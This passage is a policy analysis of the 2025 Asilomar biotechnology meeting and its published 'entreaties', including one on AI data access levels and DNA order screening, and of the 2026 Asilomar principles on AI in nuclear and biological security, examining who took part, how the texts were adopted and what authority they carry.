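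The other four themes were pathogens and biological weapons, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and the future of biotechnology, including who should control it. The organisers of the 1975 meeting had kept weapons off the agenda.

Kosmehl (2025), in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, argues that the guest list was less varied than it looked. Kosmehl works for Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, and attended as one of the next-generation leaders. She thought most participants worked in biotechnology, and that many of those born abroad had trained and made their careers in the United States. Guests from the Global South had no part in organising the working groups. Kosmehl was hardly a neutral observer. However, a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes crop biotechnology, also mentions being "among the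 few Africans" there.

Abugu (2025), also from the younger cohort, was much happier with the meeting. She thought its mix of people answered the criticism that scientists had dominated in 1975, and wrote that what emerged was "not consensus, but something deeper". Her career fits Kosmehl's description, since she took her first degree in Nigeria and her later ones in Florida and North Carolina. Someone with that background can still raise questions an American colleague would miss, though she may know less about current farming in Nigeria than a farmer there.

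### Applications, funders and reporters

People had to register to attend, and the organisers turned some away. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, acknowledge that the organisers invited some critics of biotechnology, but say they knew of at least one critical scientist who had been refused. With only about 300 places, the organisers would have had to reject some people anyway, so the refusals do not prove that they screened applicants for their opinions. This would be easier to check if they had published their criteria and the number of applicants, as the United Nations later did for its AI panel.

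The event's funders included Rice University's School of Humanities and its synthetic biology institute, which also paid for six graduate students and four scholars from the southern United States to attend. The event was part of a series that depends on a gift from Gordon Cain, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. Other supporters included the drug company Amgen and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The organisers said that funders had no direct influence on the event's design or aims. Stevens and Newman were unconvinced, and recalled Sheldon Krimsky's observation that scientists seldom think money affects them.

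The research grants participants depended on may have mattered more than the conference budget. Kosmehl recounts that someone suggested biologists refuse money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, because the work might have military uses. People laughed politely, and one replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left."

Reporters had to identify themselves, and any working discussion could go off the record. The organisers encouraged reporters to publish nothing until the meeting ended, a weaker request than the 1975 embargo. An NPR story, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (Michigan Public, 2025), came out during the meeting. The public could visit the historical exhibits in the chapel, and small groups could stand outside the workshop rooms while younger participants told them about the issues.

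### "Screened participants"

During the meeting, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement rejecting it. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that they called the meeting "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". The organisations work on subjects such as farming, pesticides and human genetics. The signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology on the precautionary principle, which means acting against a plausible danger before it is proven. They said a regulator needs political authority, financial independence and clearly defined responsibilities.

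The meeting was closed, and the organisers did screen who could attend. The phrase "those who stand to gain" fits many of the biotechnologists, but not the historians, the Indigenous participants or Kosmehl. The demand for government regulation was compatible with the meeting, because nobody there could make rules and many participants wanted governments to act. A harder problem for both sides was that the American government was then cutting research budgets and, in Kosmehl's view, was unlikely to regulate much in this field.

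Some contentious subjects got little or no discussion. Cobb lists three:

- the genetic alteration of human beings
- "gain of function" experiments, in which virologists study how dangerous a natural virus might become
- gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population

Stevens and Newman had complained beforehand that human genetic engineering was missing from the agenda, as it had been in 1975. But the organisers had explicitly raised gain of function, and critics of gene drives attended, so the agenda and the guest list do not fully explain the silence. Cobb suggests people concentrated on technology with commercial applications, which gain-of-function research lacks. Absences may also have mattered, since Stevens and Newman saw no sign that the researchers and journalists who had challenged the official account of COVID-19's origins would take part.

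### Thirty names

With so many subjects, the participants soon found they could not agree on even one position paper for each theme. Instead, they drafted nearly 30 outlines and revised them over the next three months, partly online. The organisers published any text that at least 10% of the attendees, or about 30 people, agreed to support by name as authors or endorsers. They called the texts "entreaties" so that people could sign without accepting every detail. They published 27 of them in June 2025.

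The 90% rule of 2017 allowed slightly more than a tenth of the voters to remove a principle. In 2025, a tenth of the attendees, or 30 people, could publish an entreaty, and the rest could not vote against it. Half of the younger cohort would have been enough to publish one, and ten separate groups of 30 could have published ten texts that contradicted one another.

The number of entreaties is also a poor guide to how many people took part. Each needed at least 30 signatures, so the 27 entreaties needed at least 810, an average of 2.7 for each of the 300 attendees. The same 30 people could have signed all of them, though the signatures were surely more spread out than that. Readers can count the names under any one text, but people may not have signed because they disagreed, weren't interested or had too much email.

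The low threshold did allow the collection to include disagreement. Two entreaties deal with biotechnology in conservation, where people disagree about whether to bring back extinct animals such as the mammoth. Both present the case on each side and express hope that the two camps can work together. Other entreaties differ in their expectations of society. Some propose fairly detailed rules for the existing industry, while others call for a "community-centered innovation ecosystem" with neighbourhood laboratories and other forms of ownership. Cobb sees no contradiction in asking for small reforms now and larger changes later. A legislator with limited time would still have to choose among the proposals, and the collection does not rank them by priority.

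Some entreaties make few proposals that anyone could vote on. In *On Trust*, Kong (2025) reflects on the participants' "feelings of service and the weight of history". *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) presents a video from a workshop on Indigenous biotechnologies. Kosmehl objected that the discussions of this subject treated Indigenous peoples as owners of "natural capital", although many of their representatives at UN negotiations want strict regulation.

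The 2025 rule made it easier for participants to publish a position on biological weapons. In 1975 the organisers dropped the plasmid group's clause on weapons, but under the 2025 rule, 30 supporters could have published it on their own. One of the 27 entreaties condemns biological weapons, and its supporters did not have to win over everybody who came to discuss synthetic cells.

The participants gave up the chance to state what the meeting as a whole believed. A minister who reads an entreaty cannot tell whether most of the other attendees opposed it or never read it. The organisers could have kept the low threshold and also asked all 300 people to mark each text as "support", "oppose" or "no opinion". That would have taken everyone more time, but it would have protected minority views while showing how many attendees shared them.

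### Levels of access for biological AI

The organisers planned four working groups on AI, but Kosmehl reports that only two met. Their main product was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology", which Cobb calls the most detailed of the entreaties. Michael Imperiale, one of its leaders, told Michigan Public that researchers should not be the only people with a say in how science moves forward.

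Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a case the data group discussed. Evo 2 is an AI model that was trained on an enormous collection of genomes and can write new genetic sequences. Its developers left known human viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Within a month of publication, a user had restored the virus data and posted the altered model online.

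The entreaty's main idea is a set of "data access levels", modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories that grew out of the 1975 meeting. The riskier an AI model, the fewer people could use it. The entreaty also proposes that companies making DNA and other molecules to order screen for harmful products that AI has designed, including ones unlike anything known. They would log orders confidentially under "selective revelation", which keeps the details hidden unless there is a reason to look.

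Evo 2 illustrates a weakness in the comparison with laboratory levels. A laboratory can contain a dangerous germ, but a developer who has published a model cannot get the copies back. Access levels would therefore have to apply before release, and somebody would need the power to delay it. The entreaty describes levels as insufficient and suggests adding encryption, watermarks and checks on users' credentials. It may be more practical to screen orders, because a person with a harmful design still needs the molecule itself, which many people would have to buy from a company. Checking credentials could also conflict with the entreaty on neighbourhood laboratories, whose members may have no university or employer to vouch for them.

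AI also appears in the collection as a tool. Some of the entreaties include debates that AI simulated.

### Promises and requests

In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis of the whole collection in *Trends in Biotechnology*. They sorted the entreaties into six groups: regulatory, governance, release, data, research and community. Brigitte Nerlich, who discusses their article on the blog Making Science Public, thinks they work hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree, and she welcomes their acceptance of disagreement. But signing one entreaty did not mean accepting the others, so readers cannot treat the reconciled version as the participants' view.

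Nerlich's larger argument uses speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to explain how people do things by speaking. The theory calls a promise a "commissive", because it commits the speaker to act, and a request a "directive", because it asks someone else to act. Nerlich reads the 1975 statement as a promise, which the NIH could convert into rules, and the entreaties as only requests. She writes that the signatories of the entreaties did not commit themselves to anything, so a regulator has no promise to convert.

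She is mostly right about 1975. Many of the people who voted for the statement were doing the experiments or planning them, and they agreed on how they would proceed. But until the NIH made the statement a condition of funding, it was only a request to Stanley Cohen, who voted against it, and to the biologists who did not attend.

Her claim that a request gives a regulator nothing to work with is too strong. The moratorium letter of 1974 contained a request as well as a promise, and the request led to the NIH committee that later adopted the Asilomar statement. A government could also require DNA companies by law to screen their orders, even if the people who suggested it had promised nothing. The government would need a clear description of who must do what, and the AI entreaty partly provides one.

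A promise does add something, because a researcher who agrees to restrict her own laboratory shows that she thinks the rule is workable and worth the sacrifice. Participants who build biological AI models could have promised to have outsiders test their models before release. Biologists had recently shown that such restraint was still possible. Shortly before the 2025 meeting, a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota called for a moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Some of the moratorium's supporters worked in the field themselves. Restraint was probably easier because mirror life, like recombinant DNA in 1974, was a single, new subject that nobody was yet selling.

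The most important difference from 1975 was that the participants of 2025 had no agency ready to act on what they wrote. The NIH committee had been ready to act as soon as the first meeting ended. Even if Todd Treangen, Vicky Yao and their co-authors had written the AI entreaty as a promise, no agency would have been waiting for it.

The results have attracted some official interest. *The Future of Biotech Governance*, a press release from the international research centre ICGEB, says they are already entering policy processes. It cites a workshop at Stanford where one of the centre's scientists drew on them to help develop guidance for the OECD. Campos also presented the meeting at a workshop with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. These are opportunities for the results to be adopted, but neither a workshop nor OECD guidance can penalise anyone.

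### Nuclear and biological weapons, April 2026

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) convened the 2026 meeting. CNS is a Middlebury College research centre in nearby Monterey that studies how to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to its *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), participants came from AI companies, American national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and other research institutions. George C. Lee II, a 1988 Middlebury graduate, funded the meeting. A George Lee of Goldman Sachs, presumably the same man, spoke on a panel.

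*Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), the programme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 42 speakers and moderators. Sixteen worked at the centre or elsewhere in Middlebury. Two came from leading AI developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute moderated a panel, and the keynote speaker, Robin Geiss, directed the UN's institute for disarmament research. The list includes no one from a union, a patients' group or an organisation of people living near nuclear sites. A narrow list is easier to defend for this meeting than for one on AI in general, because few people know how nuclear command systems work and some of what they know is secret.

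The organisers gave little time to principles. Small groups could discuss them on the first afternoon "if time permits", and the two-hour last session had to cover them along with research gaps and proposals for governing AI in both fields.

### Seven principles from five people

The principles appeared on 18 June, ten weeks after the meeting. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) state in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants. The secretariat had five members, four from the centre and one independent consultant.

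| Principle | What it asks for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | AI strengthens the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons | Not stated |
| Human control | AI never starts or authorises a nuclear strike, and people can review and override its advice | Nuclear-armed states, by implication |
| Nonproliferation and stability | Safer research, limits on risky behaviour and better communication in a crisis | Mainly governments, by implication |
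| Anticipating risks | Companies assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow | Frontier AI developers |
| Monitoring | AI helps inspectors without lowering standards of evidence or privacy | Inspectors and their suppliers, by implication |
| Global inclusion | All humanity benefits, and limits on access go with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking weapons | Mainly governments, by implication |
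| Disinformation and attacks | Safeguards against convincing falsehoods and against attacks on nuclear and biological sites | Not stated |

Only the fourth principle makes clear who has a duty. Several of the others describe what "AI systems" must or must not do, without specifying whether the duty belongs to the developer, the buyer or the officer using the system.

The second principle sets the strictest test, that armed forces should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when the systems are "shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". A system that left the risk unchanged would fail. The test would be very hard to apply, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and there are no data for calculating a change in the risk. The demand that civilian and military authorities be able to audit such systems is easier to check, at least for the governments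 that own them.

The principle on global inclusion is mainly about sharing benefits and avoiding new divisions between countries. It also calls for "shared strategic understanding", but it does not say that more countries should help to write the rules. A session on international perspectives had three speakers, covering South Asia, China, and Europe and Russia, all of whom worked at American institutions. It ran at the same time as two other sessions. None of the 42 people on the programme had an employer in China, India, Africa or Latin America. The principle refers to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries may have nuclear weapons and the others agree not to. Governments of those other countries have long complained about that bargain, so they might well have wanted a tougher principle.

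Leaving the text to five people let them keep it short and consistent, without removing whatever one guest in ten disliked. Employees of OpenAI or the Swiss foreign ministry can usually speak at a conference more freely than they can endorse a text, so dropping the vote probably made it easier for such people to come. The secretariat could also be blunt, and wrote that companies' legal and financial obligations should reflect the "overriding priority of preventing extinction risks", wording that company lawyers might have wanted to soften.

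But the principles have the authority of only five people, who would have needed 25 more names to publish an entreaty in 2025. The title and the mention of 100 experts could easily lead a hurried reader to think that the whole meeting had agreed. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) could give the same impression when they write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that the principles "arose from" the conference. They regard the AI industry's presence as crucial, yet nobody can tell whether the guests from OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted the principle about developers. An email survey during the ten weeks of drafting could have shown how many participants agreed, without naming them.

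### The Asilomar Process

The secretariat calls the principles the first statement of an "Asilomar Process" and says it may revise them. Its members want a standing forum in which AI developers and security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. In July they argued for it again in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). The follow-up so far has been mainly articles, and no government or company appears to have adopted the principles.

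Governments had already shown how hard this would be. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and the 2026 conference ended before the principles came out. Herzog and colleagues report that specific language on AI and nuclear risk disappeared from its final draft. The conference then failed to agree on any outcome document, so the principles might have made little difference even if the secretariat had finished them sooner.

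In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Through a new project, it is looking for measures that leaders in Beijing and Washington might accept. The Asilomar secretariat instead started from what it thought was right and must now find out which governments and companies agree.
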